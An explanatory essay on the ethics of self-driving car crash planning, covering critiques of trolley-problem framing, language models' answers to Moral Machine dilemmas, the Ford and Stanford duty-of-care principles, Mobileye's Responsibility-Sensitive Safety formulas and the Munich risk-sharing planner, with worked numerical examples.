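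Nyholm and Smids (2016) dispute the comparison with the trolley problem in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. The person at the switch makes one choice on the spot, knows exactly what each option will do, and need not worry about blame or liability. The people who program a car set a policy in advance for many possible crashes, know only the probabilities of different outcomes, and have to consider who will be responsible for the result.

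The first uncertainty is what the car can detect. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, reports that a widely used computer vision system his team tested often missed people in yellow high-visibility clothing, sometimes for long stretches of video. Nobody should rely on a system like that to judge a pedestrian's age or profession. Better perception would weaken this objection, and Widen has seen software at Georgia Tech that can give different weights to different people in a street scene. Koopman expects people to game any such scheme, for example by wearing scrubs if cars used them to recognise and protect hospital staff.

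Other critics think the debate is about the wrong moment. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, cited by Martinho and colleagues, points to ordinary situations, such as crossroads and crosswalks with poor visibility, where a company's decision affects a whole fleet. Critics also find the trolley cases inconsistent, because they give the car enough control to determine whom it hits but not enough to avoid a crash. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist on Koopman's roundtable, says learner drivers already know a better answer, which is to slow down on a narrow street in case somebody steps out. He calls such opportunities to avoid a crash "upstream decision points". Thornton's crosswalk controller, which had the car approach a parked vehicle at 2 m/s, was an attempt to use one.

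Slowing down makes dilemmas rarer, but a company still has to decide how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth. Some unavoidable crashes will also remain. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that even if no programmer has thought about such a crash, the car's general driving software will determine how it reacts.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the stylised cases as a way to find principles. Changing one detail of a case while keeping the rest fixed shows whether that detail matters morally, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause. Engineers can then apply the principle to messier situations. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who all worked on the Moral Machine, accept that a car will rarely face a choice between two certain deaths. They think the real decisions are about who bears slightly more risk,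 and that these small shifts in risk add up over a fleet.

Anyone who makes this last defence concedes much of what the critics say. If the decisions that matter are small shifts in risk on ordinary trips, engineers need to know how people want to divide those risks, and the Moral Machine's questions covered only deaths that were certain to happen.

### What companies write about crashes

Car companies have mostly stayed out of this argument in public. Martinho and colleagues reviewed 86 documents from companies with permits to test in California and found no description of a car that must choose between lives. The companies instead wrote about rare "edge cases" and ways to prepare for them, such as simulation, radar and lower speeds where something blocks the view.

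Nuro, which designs small delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest when it wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of humans above that of its cargo. This choice is easy because the vehicle carries only goods. To make a similar statement, a company whose cars carry passengers would have to tell its customers how it weighs their lives against those of pedestrians.

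The documents also did not discuss fairness and discrimination, the subject of rule 9. However, companies write such reports for investors, customers and regulators, and the review covered only documents published up to 2020. It could not determine why the companies left these subjects out. Engineers may believe that braking is enough, or lawyers may not want a written record of whom the car would hit.

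### Training for the crash or for the whole drive

Basl and Behrends think both sides have misunderstood how trolley cases bear on design. People they call trolley optimists would decide what is right in a trolley case and program the car to do the same in a similar crash. One version would use data from the Moral Machine to let the public decide. Trolley pessimists reject this approach because real crashes involve uncertainty and legal liability. Basl and Behrends reply that a thought experiment can include both. For example, someone could ask whether to pull a switch that has only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley.

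Basl and Behrends base their own pessimism on machine learning. Engineers shape a learned system by choosing its training examples, and the examples for one kind of scene can affect how the car behaves in others. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about how many of these examples should show unavoidable crashes. One wants very few, because such crashes are rare and too much training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving. The other wants more, believing that the car must do the right thing when it matters most.

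Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet trained only on ordinary driving kills 100 people a year. Training for dilemmas would save two of those people by teaching the cars to hit smaller groups, but would make normal driving slightly worse and kill five others. The trolley-case principle of saving as many lives as possible still applies, but to the choice of training data rather than to the crash. A programmer who follows it should leave out the dilemmas, even though the car may then occasionally hit five people instead of one.

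The argument depends on whether training on crashes makes ordinary driving worse, and Basl and Behrends give no measurements. It is less convincing for a car with modular software, because engineers could add a rule to the motion planner that applies only when every trajectory leads to a collision, without changing the rest. But a car that wrongly judged a crash unavoidable could swerve into someone when braking would have hurt nobody, so designers would still have to consider the harm the rule does outside real dilemmas.

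### Why principled answers are hard to give

The difficulty is easier to see in an ordinary manoeuvre than in a crash. A hypothetical fleet overtakes cyclists 500 million times a year, each time with a car coming the other way. Engineers must decide whether to leave a wide gap beside the cyclist or to drive 10 centimetres closer, which leaves more room for the oncoming car. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, hitting an oncoming car does 1 unit of harm and hitting a cyclist does 1.5. The last column gives the individual risk to the cyclist or the oncoming driver, whichever is larger, in hundred-millionths of a unit.

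| Position | Cyclists hit per year | Oncoming cars hit per year | Total harm | Highest risk to one person per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide berth | 10 | 20 | 35 | 4 (oncoming driver) |
| 10 cm closer | 15 | 10 | 32.5 | 4.5 (cyclist) |

Moral theories disagree about which row is better. A utilitarian, who wants the least total harm, would drive closer to the cyclist. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls, who judge an arrangement by how it treats the person who does worst under it, would stay farther away. Someone who believes drivers have a duty not to shift danger onto people unprotected by a vehicle body might do the same. Scholars have proposed each of these approaches as the basis for a car's software, and no experiment can establish which is correct.

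The estimates are uncertain too. If hitting a cyclist does more than twice as much harm as hitting an oncoming car, the wide berth causes less total harm, and the utilitarian would favor it instead. A year of driving might not be enough to tell which position is more dangerous for cyclists, since the yearly count could easily vary by several collisions by chance alone.

On a single pass, the closer position increases the cyclist's probability of being hit by 1 in 100 million, and few cyclists would object to a risk that small. Over all the trips in the year, however, five more cyclists and ten fewer oncoming cars are hit. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge the policy by those totals or by the strongest complaint any one person could make. The totals also don't show who bears the risk, because someone who cycles to work every day is exposed far more often than someone who cycles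 twice a year.

Finally, in a learned system, perhaps nobody chose the 10 centimetres, because the network learned from human drivers how much distance to keep. Koopman explains that safety engineers traditionally write down what a system should do and then test whether it does it. With machine learning, part of what the system should do is only implicit in what it has learned, so engineers may not know what to test. Marilyn Wolf, another engineer on the roundtable, adds that a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. A company could therefore agree on a principle and still be unable to show that its cars follow it.

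### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have recently put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, partly because developers are exploring the use of such models in cars. These tests record a model's written answers, which may differ from how a driving system would steer.

Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models. Many shared the main human preferences but applied them more rigidly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, favoured humans over pets by more than 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Updates could also reverse a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, and a later one favoured pedestrians just as strongly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports similar exaggeration and notes that models' answers vary with the language of the question.

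Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model configurations and combined the nine preferences into one measure of distance from the human average:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between model and human on the nine preferences)

Larger models were closer to people, though the improvement was slow. A model with ten times as many parameters (learned numerical values) was about 21% closer on average. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

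Takemoto calls this closeness "alignment", but it is a poor target for a car. A model that matched the human average exactly would favour the young, the fit, women and people of high status, and a car that acted on those preferences in Germany would break rule 9. The human average also comes mostly from participants in Western countries, as Takemoto acknowledges.

It is also doubtful whether the models have stable preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's earlier experiment with a small Llama 2 model and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) or gave no valid answer almost every time, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed. They also found that the original scenarios did not distribute traits such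 as age evenly between the two labels, so a model biased towards one label could appear to have a preference about age. Even in balanced scenarios, small changes to the prompt altered the preferences of every model they tested. Takemoto's 2026 study used the earlier procedure, so some of the improvement with size may come from larger models being less sensitive to labels.

Models' answers also change with the persona they are told to adopt. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) instructed three models to answer as a person of a certain age, religion or political outlook, among other traits. Political identity had an especially large effect. GPT-4o favoured people of high status when answering as a conservative and people of low status when answering as a progressive. Human participants' preferences had barely differed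 by politics.

Even in the classic trolley cases, a language model's answers can depend on the wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports tests with different wordings of the footbridge case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a large person in front of the trolley. OpenAI's o3-mini approved of pushing in 2% of its answers to the original wording and in 71% of its answers to another.

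## Planners built on legal duties: the Ford and Stanford principles and Mobileye's safety rules

Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview with Christian Gerdes, some Ford staff wanted to know whether that policy applied to automated cars, and when, if ever, such a car could rightly break a traffic rule. They worked on these questions with Gerdes, one of the Stanford engineers behind the crosswalk controller. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) gives the group's answer, which is that legislators and courts have already settled most of the ethics of driving, so a company can build its motion planner on what they decided.

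D'Amato and colleagues describe driving as a social contract, in which all road users accept duties to one another so that everyone can travel safely. In their view, the terms are already in the traffic code, court rulings and jury instructions. The central term is the duty of care, the legal duty to act with reasonable care toward other road users. A driver who meets it has done what ethics requires and doesn't have to work out which crash would be best for society. To support this, they cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 paper on the trolley problem for the idea that rights outweigh total benefit. However, Thomson accepted in that paper that a bystander may divert the trolley.

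The traffic code alone gives engineers too little detail. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that American states adapt, tells drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practicable" and to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance. Courts sometimes clarify such phrases. In *Leming v. Texas*, judges wrote that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. But a state court's ruling holds only in that state, and very few traffic cases reach an appeal, so courts haven't ruled on many points.

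### The principles in order

D'Amato and colleagues rank their principles, and a lower one never overrides a higher one:

- Principle 0: keep a strict duty of care to every road user, and never breach the duty owed to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: set aside a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would do more harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.
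- Principle 2A: otherwise, obey every explicit rule, such as a speed limit.
- Principle 2B: where a rule calls for judgement, choose manoeuvres that help the car or other road users to keep moving, provided that they create no unreasonable risk.

Whether the car stuck behind a delivery van may pass depends on the wording of the local law. Some codes forbid crossing into the opposite lane except to get round a hazard or obstruction. Under Principle 2B, the planner may then treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and pass it when the way is reasonably safe. If the code simply forbids crossing, the car has to wait, because only an imminent collision would justify breaking the rule. For the same reason, it would stay behind the slow cyclist on the road with the double yellow line, where the Delft researchers' guidelines would let it overtake.

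### The necessity defence

Principle 1 comes from the defence of necessity. A defendant who pleads necessity admits to breaking the law but argues there was no reasonable alternative. In *People v. Morris*, a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that the law cannot reasonably expect a citizen to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

States define the defence differently. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the defendant must have reasonably believed there was a danger and must not have intentionally caused it. The danger must have been real and imminent and have threatened significant harm to someone. The defendant must have broken the law to avoid the danger, with no other reasonable way to do so, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

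Comparing harms is difficult for software, so D'Amato and colleagues simplify the last condition. They count a collision of any severity as harm and rule out manoeuvres that breach the duty owed to a third party. Swerving across a painted line without hitting anyone easily meets this condition, but swerving into a lane the car cannot see may count as negligence, because nobody could have predicted what harm it would do.

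If a car creates its own emergency, for instance by passing a parked lorry too fast, its maker could lose the necessity defence. D'Amato and colleagues still want the car to break the traffic rule to avoid the pedestrian, because they consider that the ethical outcome even if a court later finds the car at fault.

### Three envelopes and an order of fallbacks

To turn the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues define three nested zones around the car. The zones can vary in size with speed, weather and the kind of road user nearby.

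The ride comfort envelope is the outermost. When another road user comes inside it, the car may have to brake or steer more sharply than its passengers would like. A manufacturer can set this distance to suit its brand's driving style.

The duty of care envelope lies inside it and is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user or object. Its size depends on how hard the car can brake and steer on the road surface, on the traffic code, and on what other people can reasonably be expected to do.

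The collision envelope is the outline of the car, plus a margin for sensor error if necessary. The car may break a traffic rule only when a collision is imminent, meaning that the planner predicts something will enter the envelope.

The planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead. D'Amato and colleagues call whoever or whatever is about to come too close the "imminent hazard". If the planner cannot find a trajectory that satisfies every requirement, it gives them up in a fixed order:

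1. In normal driving, it keeps everyone outside the comfort and duty of care envelopes and obeys the traffic code.
2. If that is impossible, it sacrifices comfort.
3. If it still cannot keep the duty of care distance to the hazard, it lets that distance shrink and restores it within a reasonable time. It keeps the full distance to everyone else and continues to obey the code.
4. If it predicts a collision that no lawful trajectory avoids, it may break the code. It must still keep the duty of care distance to everyone but the hazard, and by the end of the trajectory it must be able to return to lawful driving or reach a safe state.
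5. If no such trajectory exists either, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the collision, again without drawing anyone else in.

If the sensors fail during an emergency, the car acts as if the hazard is still there and follows the same step as closely as it can.

### Two scenes with a pedestrian

D'Amato and colleagues test the order on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, where a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of the car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead. Braking hard at 7 m/s², the car needs almost 29 metres to stop, so if it only brakes, it will hit the pedestrian at about 7 m/s (16 mph). If it steers instead, it has 1.25 seconds to move sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², first to steer out and then to straighten up, it can shift about 2 metres, which may be enough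 to miss someone who has only just left the kerb.

In the first scene, every lawful trajectory ends in a collision, but the opposite lane is empty and crossing the double yellow line endangers nobody. The planner has reached step 4, so the car crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns to its lane.

In the second scene, another car is coming the other way. Swerving would bring that car inside the duty of care envelope, which Principle 0 forbids. The planner falls back to step 5 and brakes as hard as possible in its own lane, although it predicts that it will hit the pedestrian. It does not compare the pedestrian's likely injuries with those of the oncoming driver, or count the people in the other car.

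Gerdes defends this by saying that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it. The pedestrian broke the duty of care and the oncoming driver did not, so the driver should not be put at risk. But D'Amato and colleagues list other sources of an imminent hazard, including falling objects and the automated car's own failure to keep its distance. If the car's perception software overlooked a pedestrian who had the right of way, that pedestrian would still be the hazard, and the car would hit someone who had done nothing wrong. The only justification for sparing the oncoming driver would then be the driver's innocence, which the pedestrian shares.

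The wording is also unclear about property. D'Amato and colleagues' general rule forbids the planner from intentionally bringing "other actors and/or objects" inside the duty of care envelope. Taken literally, this would forbid scraping an empty parked car to save the pedestrian, whereas the German ethics commission put human life ahead of property. The planner's steps for imminent collisions mention only actors and road users, so an engineer would have to decide which wording to follow.

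### Mobileye's following distance

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to carmakers, had started from the same legal duty five years earlier. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. Its rules are common-sense ones: a car must not hit someone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not take right of way that others haven't given, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

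Mobileye's parent company, Intel, also appealed to a social contract, but one made up of unspoken rules that cover what traffic law leaves undetermined (Intel, 2019). D'Amato and colleagues think the law, taken as a whole, is complete enough to program from.

Mobileye's researchers wanted a proof because test driving could not give them enough evidence. They put the fatal accident rate for human drivers at one per million hours and assumed that society would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that lower rate through test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that distance.

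For a car following another in the same lane, RSS sets a minimum gap:

safe gap = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes up to t seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

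Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind may accelerate at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| What happens | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The car behind keeps going before it responds | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 10.4 m |
| It brakes from 21.5 m/s to a stop | 21.5² ÷ (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| The car in front brakes to a stop | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | minus 25.0 m |
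| Safe gap | | 43.2 m |

The two-second rule taught to human drivers gives a gap of 40 metres at this speed. RSS gives a similar distance by assuming the worst at each step, with the car in front braking hard while the car behind is speeding up, and the car behind then braking only moderately.

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response, here braking at 4 m/s² or more once the response time is over. The proof that this prevents a collision relies on the car in front braking harder. Once the two cars are moving at the same speed, the front car becomes the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. Every dangerous episode ends with a safe gap or a standstill, so the same argument applies to the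 next one.

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this approach is appealing because it turns a question about the future into a condition that a car can check now. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions.

RSS has similar formulas for sideways distances and for cars driving towards each other. It treats a situation as dangerous only when both the lengthwise and the sideways gap are too small. When several road users are nearby, the car calculates the limit for each one and obeys the strictest.

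### What the proof covers

The 2017 paper claims that a car following its rules will never cause a crash, and that there will be no crashes at all if everybody follows them. It does not claim that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with traffic on every side, can do nothing if the cars around it all steer into it.

Both promises assume that the car in front will not brake harder than the formula allows and that the car behind can reach its own braking rate on that surface. If the car in front hits a wall and stops dead, the formula would have required a gap of 68 metres rather than 43. Even with a 43-metre gap, a following car that braked at 8 m/s² instead of 4 would stop in about 39 metres and just avoid the collision, so the formula leaves some room for error. The promises also assume that the sensors report correct positions and speeds. The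 proof does not cover a pedestrian whom the perception software has missed.

Hasuo adds that researchers have to write and prove the rules for one kind of scene at a time, and there are a huge number of scenes. It is also hard to prove that a planner containing neural networks obeys the rules. As a practical solution, Hasuo proposes letting the complicated planner drive while a simple program monitors the RSS distances. When the car is about to violate one of these distances, the program takes over and makes the proper response.

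With this arrangement, even if nobody can explain why an end-to-end model chose a trajectory, an investigator can calculate whether the gap was safe and whether the car braked in time. In scenes that no rule covers, the model's choices go unchecked.

### From formula to standards and products

An industry alliance in China approved a standard based on RSS, numbered 0116-2019. The engineering association IEEE took a more neutral approach in its standard 2846, which sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active, with a 2025 amendment. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road. The question is whether a human driver would expect the pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment, or would rely on experience of what pedestrians usually do.

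A companion document from 2024 helps developers find numerical values for these assumptions. The IEEE working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception or prediction.

Mobileye says it bases the driving policy in its own vehicles on RSS. IAA Mobility's *Mobileye Enters the Robotaxi Business, Plans to Launch Its Own Autonomous Fleet* (2026) reports that the company plans to start a robotaxi service in an American city in 2027. In March 2026, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 driving under European rules, according to Mobileye (2026). The auditors reviewed processes, policies and the division of responsibilities, so their recommendation is not evidence that the RSS distances are right.

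Mobileye has also changed its test of safety. In 2017, its researchers called it naive to rely on statistics from miles driven. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires that the system fail no more often than human drivers and that it eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

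As for the Ford and Stanford principles, Gerdes said in January 2023 that Ford was using them to develop requirements for automated vehicles.

### Who turns "reasonable" into a number

A planner needs a figure for a reasonable distance, whereas a human driver can keep one without specifying it. Small changes in the assumptions change that figure substantially.

| Assumptions, with both cars at 20 m/s | Safe gap |
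|---|---|
| As in the example above | 43 m |
| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| The car in front can stop instantly | 68 m |
| Hasuo's sample values: 0.3 s response, 2 m/s² acceleration | 34 m |

A longer gap allows for more of what might happen, but other drivers will keep moving into it, forcing the automated car to slow down each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. Engineers can find candidate values in research such as Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), which used the IEEE standard's method to express reasonably predictable behaviour as numerical limits on how other road users move. But if engineers take such limits from ordinary traffic, they also adopt local drivers' habits, good and bad.

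D'Amato and colleagues leave the braking rate to developers, and they want courts to judge programming decisions by the same standard of reasonableness as human actions. Gerdes (2023), in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, treats some freedom for developers to differ as part of the approach. The two proposals therefore make different people accountable, because an official has to defend a regulator's braking rate before anyone is hurt, while a judge and jury might not examine a company's until after a crash.

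Courts are used to deciding such questions case by case. In Florida, they presume that the driver behind caused a rear-end collision, but that driver can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the car in front stopped unexpectedly. RSS replaces the argument about what was unexpected with a fixed braking limit, 8 m/s² in the example.

A larger safety distance can even cause a crash. In the earlier scene, the oncoming car might be 130 metres away, also travelling at 20 m/s. The automated car needs 1.25 seconds to swing out past the pedestrian and another 1.25 to swing back. The two cars close 100 metres in that time, so the automated car is back in its lane with 30 metres to spare. This would badly frighten the oncoming driver, but nobody would be hit.

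With the same assumptions as before, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of about 136 metres for cars driving towards each other. A planner that used this figure as its duty of care envelope would not swerve and would hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious envelope can take away a car's means of escape, and they regard RSS distances as considerably longer than the legal duty requires. Their principles don't specify how much shorter the distance should be.

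### Obeying the law in traffic that does not

Human drivers speed, edge over lines and roll through junctions. Some people in the industry think an automated car should drive "naturalistically" and speed when everyone around it does. Gerdes rejects this because the law gives no basis for it. Mobileye likewise says its cars will never exceed the speed limit.

A car that always obeys the law can obstruct traffic. An essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society warns that programming a car to follow the law slavishly "might be foolish and dangerous." D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict compliance may reduce mobility. They argue that a company that considers a rule useless should raise it with regulators rather than let its programmers choose which laws to follow. They add that policymakers could then change how a whole fleet drives by changing the traffic code, which they can't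 do with human drivers who ignore it.

A company has good reason not to write its own exceptions to traffic law. Leaving them to the legislature preserves public control over machine autonomy, and anyone can look up the rule the car is following. But a legislature may take months or years to change a rule that other drivers already ignore.

A car that follows every explicit rule must still choose its speed. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could ride out suddenly. A car slow enough to always stop in time would block the street. Mobileye asks regulators to define the "reasonable risk" that society accepts to keep traffic moving.

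### A lawful move that leaves someone worse off

*Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes a case in which keeping every duty may lead to a worse result. An automated car has stopped at a crosswalk for a pedestrian. A distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 mph and will not stop in time. The automated car detects the danger and can pull into the next lane. If it does, the other car may hit the pedestrian. If it stays, it takes much of the impact, and its passengers may suffer only whiplash.

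American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so the car may move aside. The Ford and Stanford planner would also move aside, because its hazard is the car behind, a lawful lane change avoids the collision, and the automated car itself never comes too close to the pedestrian. The fallback order does not require the car to stay, even if it is empty.

Goodall does not think minimising total harm gives an acceptable answer either. A utilitarian car would stay even if the impact left its passenger paralysed, because the pedestrian's death would be worse. Goodall expects most people to find this unacceptable, since the passenger did nothing to cause the danger. The case is much easier if the car is empty, because driving away would protect only the vehicle.

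D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles "do not guarantee optimal outcomes", but say that in return the car contains a crash instead of spreading it, and people can trust that no engineer has calculated what their lives are worth. Gerdes adds that no system could do the utilitarian calculation reliably in the time available, because it can't predict how people will react or how an impact will injure them. This argument is stronger when a car would have to compare two groups of strangers at speed than in the case of the empty car, which has to detect only that nobody is inside and that someone is on the crosswalk.

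### The least liable design and the most ethical one

Liability gives companies a financial interest in how they program their cars. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude that manufacturers are right to worry about what juries will do. Wu (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law*, considers a company that programs its cars to steer away from a large group and towards one person because it believes that is the ethical choice. Wu argues that the company could be liable to that person, and that necessity, self-defence and the doctrine of sudden emergency would all fail as defences. Under current law, a company seems to run the least legal risk if its cars simply avoid as many collisions as they can. A company that believes its cars ought to save the group therefore has a reason not to program them that way, and Wu thinks only special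 legislation or regulation could protect it if it did.

Wu's doubts about the necessity defence do not undermine Principle 1, which relies on that defence only when the car endangers no third party. But the Ford and Stanford planner never redirects a crash towards a bystander, which also protects its maker from the lawsuit that Wu describes. A sceptic could say that the company chose a moral theory to fit its legal interests.

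Gerdes agrees that a manufacturer would probably face significant liability if its car took one life to save five, and thinks it should, because nothing in the social contract justifies such a trade. If the contract defines what drivers owe one another, then the design with the least liability is also the ethical one, and the conflict Wu describes disappears.

This approach works only if the law is ethically right. Goodall reports that many writers see the lack of a duty to rescue as a shortcoming of American law, and that many countries in Europe and Latin America punish people who fail to help. If the law defined a car's whole moral duty, leaving a pedestrian exposed could be right in one country and wrong in another. D'Amato and colleagues do not go that far. They say a car should miss the pedestrian even though its maker may lose the necessity defence, so they place a moral judgement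 above the company's legal position.

In October 2017, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, called for standards that would settle in advance who is at fault when human-driven and self-driving cars collide. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reports that some people took this, too, as an attempt to escape liability. Shashua replied that the model was meant to define safety, and that without one self-driving cars would remain a science project.

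An example in the 2017 paper shows why the suspicion persists. A pedestrian stands at a crosswalk with a red light while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car hits them, "the vehicle is not responsible". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". In the Stanford workshop, engineers had to plan for a 20% chance that a pedestrian would step out. Under RSS, that probability makes no difference because the car has priority. RSS sets only a minimum, so a planner may still slow down, but this doesn't improve the car's record under the rules.

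Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* predicts cars that are responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the rate of human drivers. That rate measures blame rather than injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fleet hits ten pedestrians a year but is never at fault, because all ten crossed on red, while a slower fleet hits four and is at fault for one. Most people would rather walk near the slower fleet, even though the first has a perfect record by Mobileye's measure.

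Mobileye's 2024 requirements partly fix this, because their comparison with human drivers covers the harm that self-driving cars add to the roads as well as who was to blame. But matching human drivers is a low standard, because human statistics include drunk drivers and people who text at the wheel, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out. A fleet could match those figures, keep every RSS distance and still hit pedestrians at red lights whom a slightly slower car would have missed.

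## A planner that shares risk among road users

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that compares how much risk each person on the street bears, which neither the Ford and Stanford planner nor Mobileye's formulas do. The three researchers, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), feared that carmakers would otherwise favour the people in their cars, for example by leaving more room for a lorry and less for a cyclist. The Munich planner counts everyone's risk, and its code is public.

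### Four steps, ten times a second

The planner repeats the same cycle throughout a drive:

1. It samples trajectories for the next two seconds, varying how far the car moves sideways and how fast it goes. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
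3. It scores the trajectories in the best level that contains any.
4. It executes the one with the lowest score, and a tenth of a second later it starts again.

The planner normally scores each trajectory on risk, comfort and progress. If no trajectory is valid, it scores them on risk alone. It has no separate program for crashes. In a dilemma, when every remaining trajectory is dangerous, it divides the risk by the same formula as on an ordinary drive.

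The maximum acceptable risk is meant to stop the car from doing something dangerous when a safer choice exists. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the same planner, describes a test on a simulated rural road with a slow scooter ahead and lorries coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtook the scooter, because the further it fell below its target speed, the more risk it would accept to regain that speed. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind, even though the planner had no specific rule about overtaking scooters.

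Choosing that limit is a political question. Speed limits already reflect how much danger a society accepts for faster traffic, but nobody has to state the amount. A single figure may also not be enough. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which describes a process for managing risk in automated driving, notes that criteria for acceptable risk come in several forms, so engineers may have to check the same risk against more than one. How society weighs different kinds of risk against each other is still unresolved.

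### Putting a number on harm

A neural network first predicts where each road user will be over the next two seconds and how uncertain each prediction is. The planner then estimates the probability of a collision by calculating how likely each road user is to be where the car plans to go.

Harm depends mostly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, the formula is:

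change in speed = m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s hits a cyclist who is riding the same way at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. The planner converts each change into a harm between 0 and 1:

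harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × change in speed − c₂))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, so that harm equals the probability of a serious injury or worse. The constant c₂ depends on which side of a vehicle takes the impact. The curve is steeper for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no bodywork around them, than for people inside vehicles.

The researchers left out age, gender and property damage, and they declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. In the crash records, crashes on the driver's side looked more harmful than those on the other side, but only because somebody is always sitting in the driver's seat, so the researchers had the planner treat both sides alike.

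Each person's risk on a trajectory is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment. A brief but dangerous moment therefore counts in full, whereas the Delft researchers' software averaged it with less dangerous ones.

### Four terms and the ideas behind them

The planner now has one risk, R, for each of the n people in the scene. Four terms turn these risks into a score.

total-risk term = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n

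This is the utilitarian term, which allows a small benefit to many people to outweigh a large risk to one.

equality term = sum of the differences between every two people's risks ÷ number of pairs

The equality term is there to prevent that. It adds a cost whenever one person bears much more risk than another.

worst-off term = (largest harm to anyone)^γ

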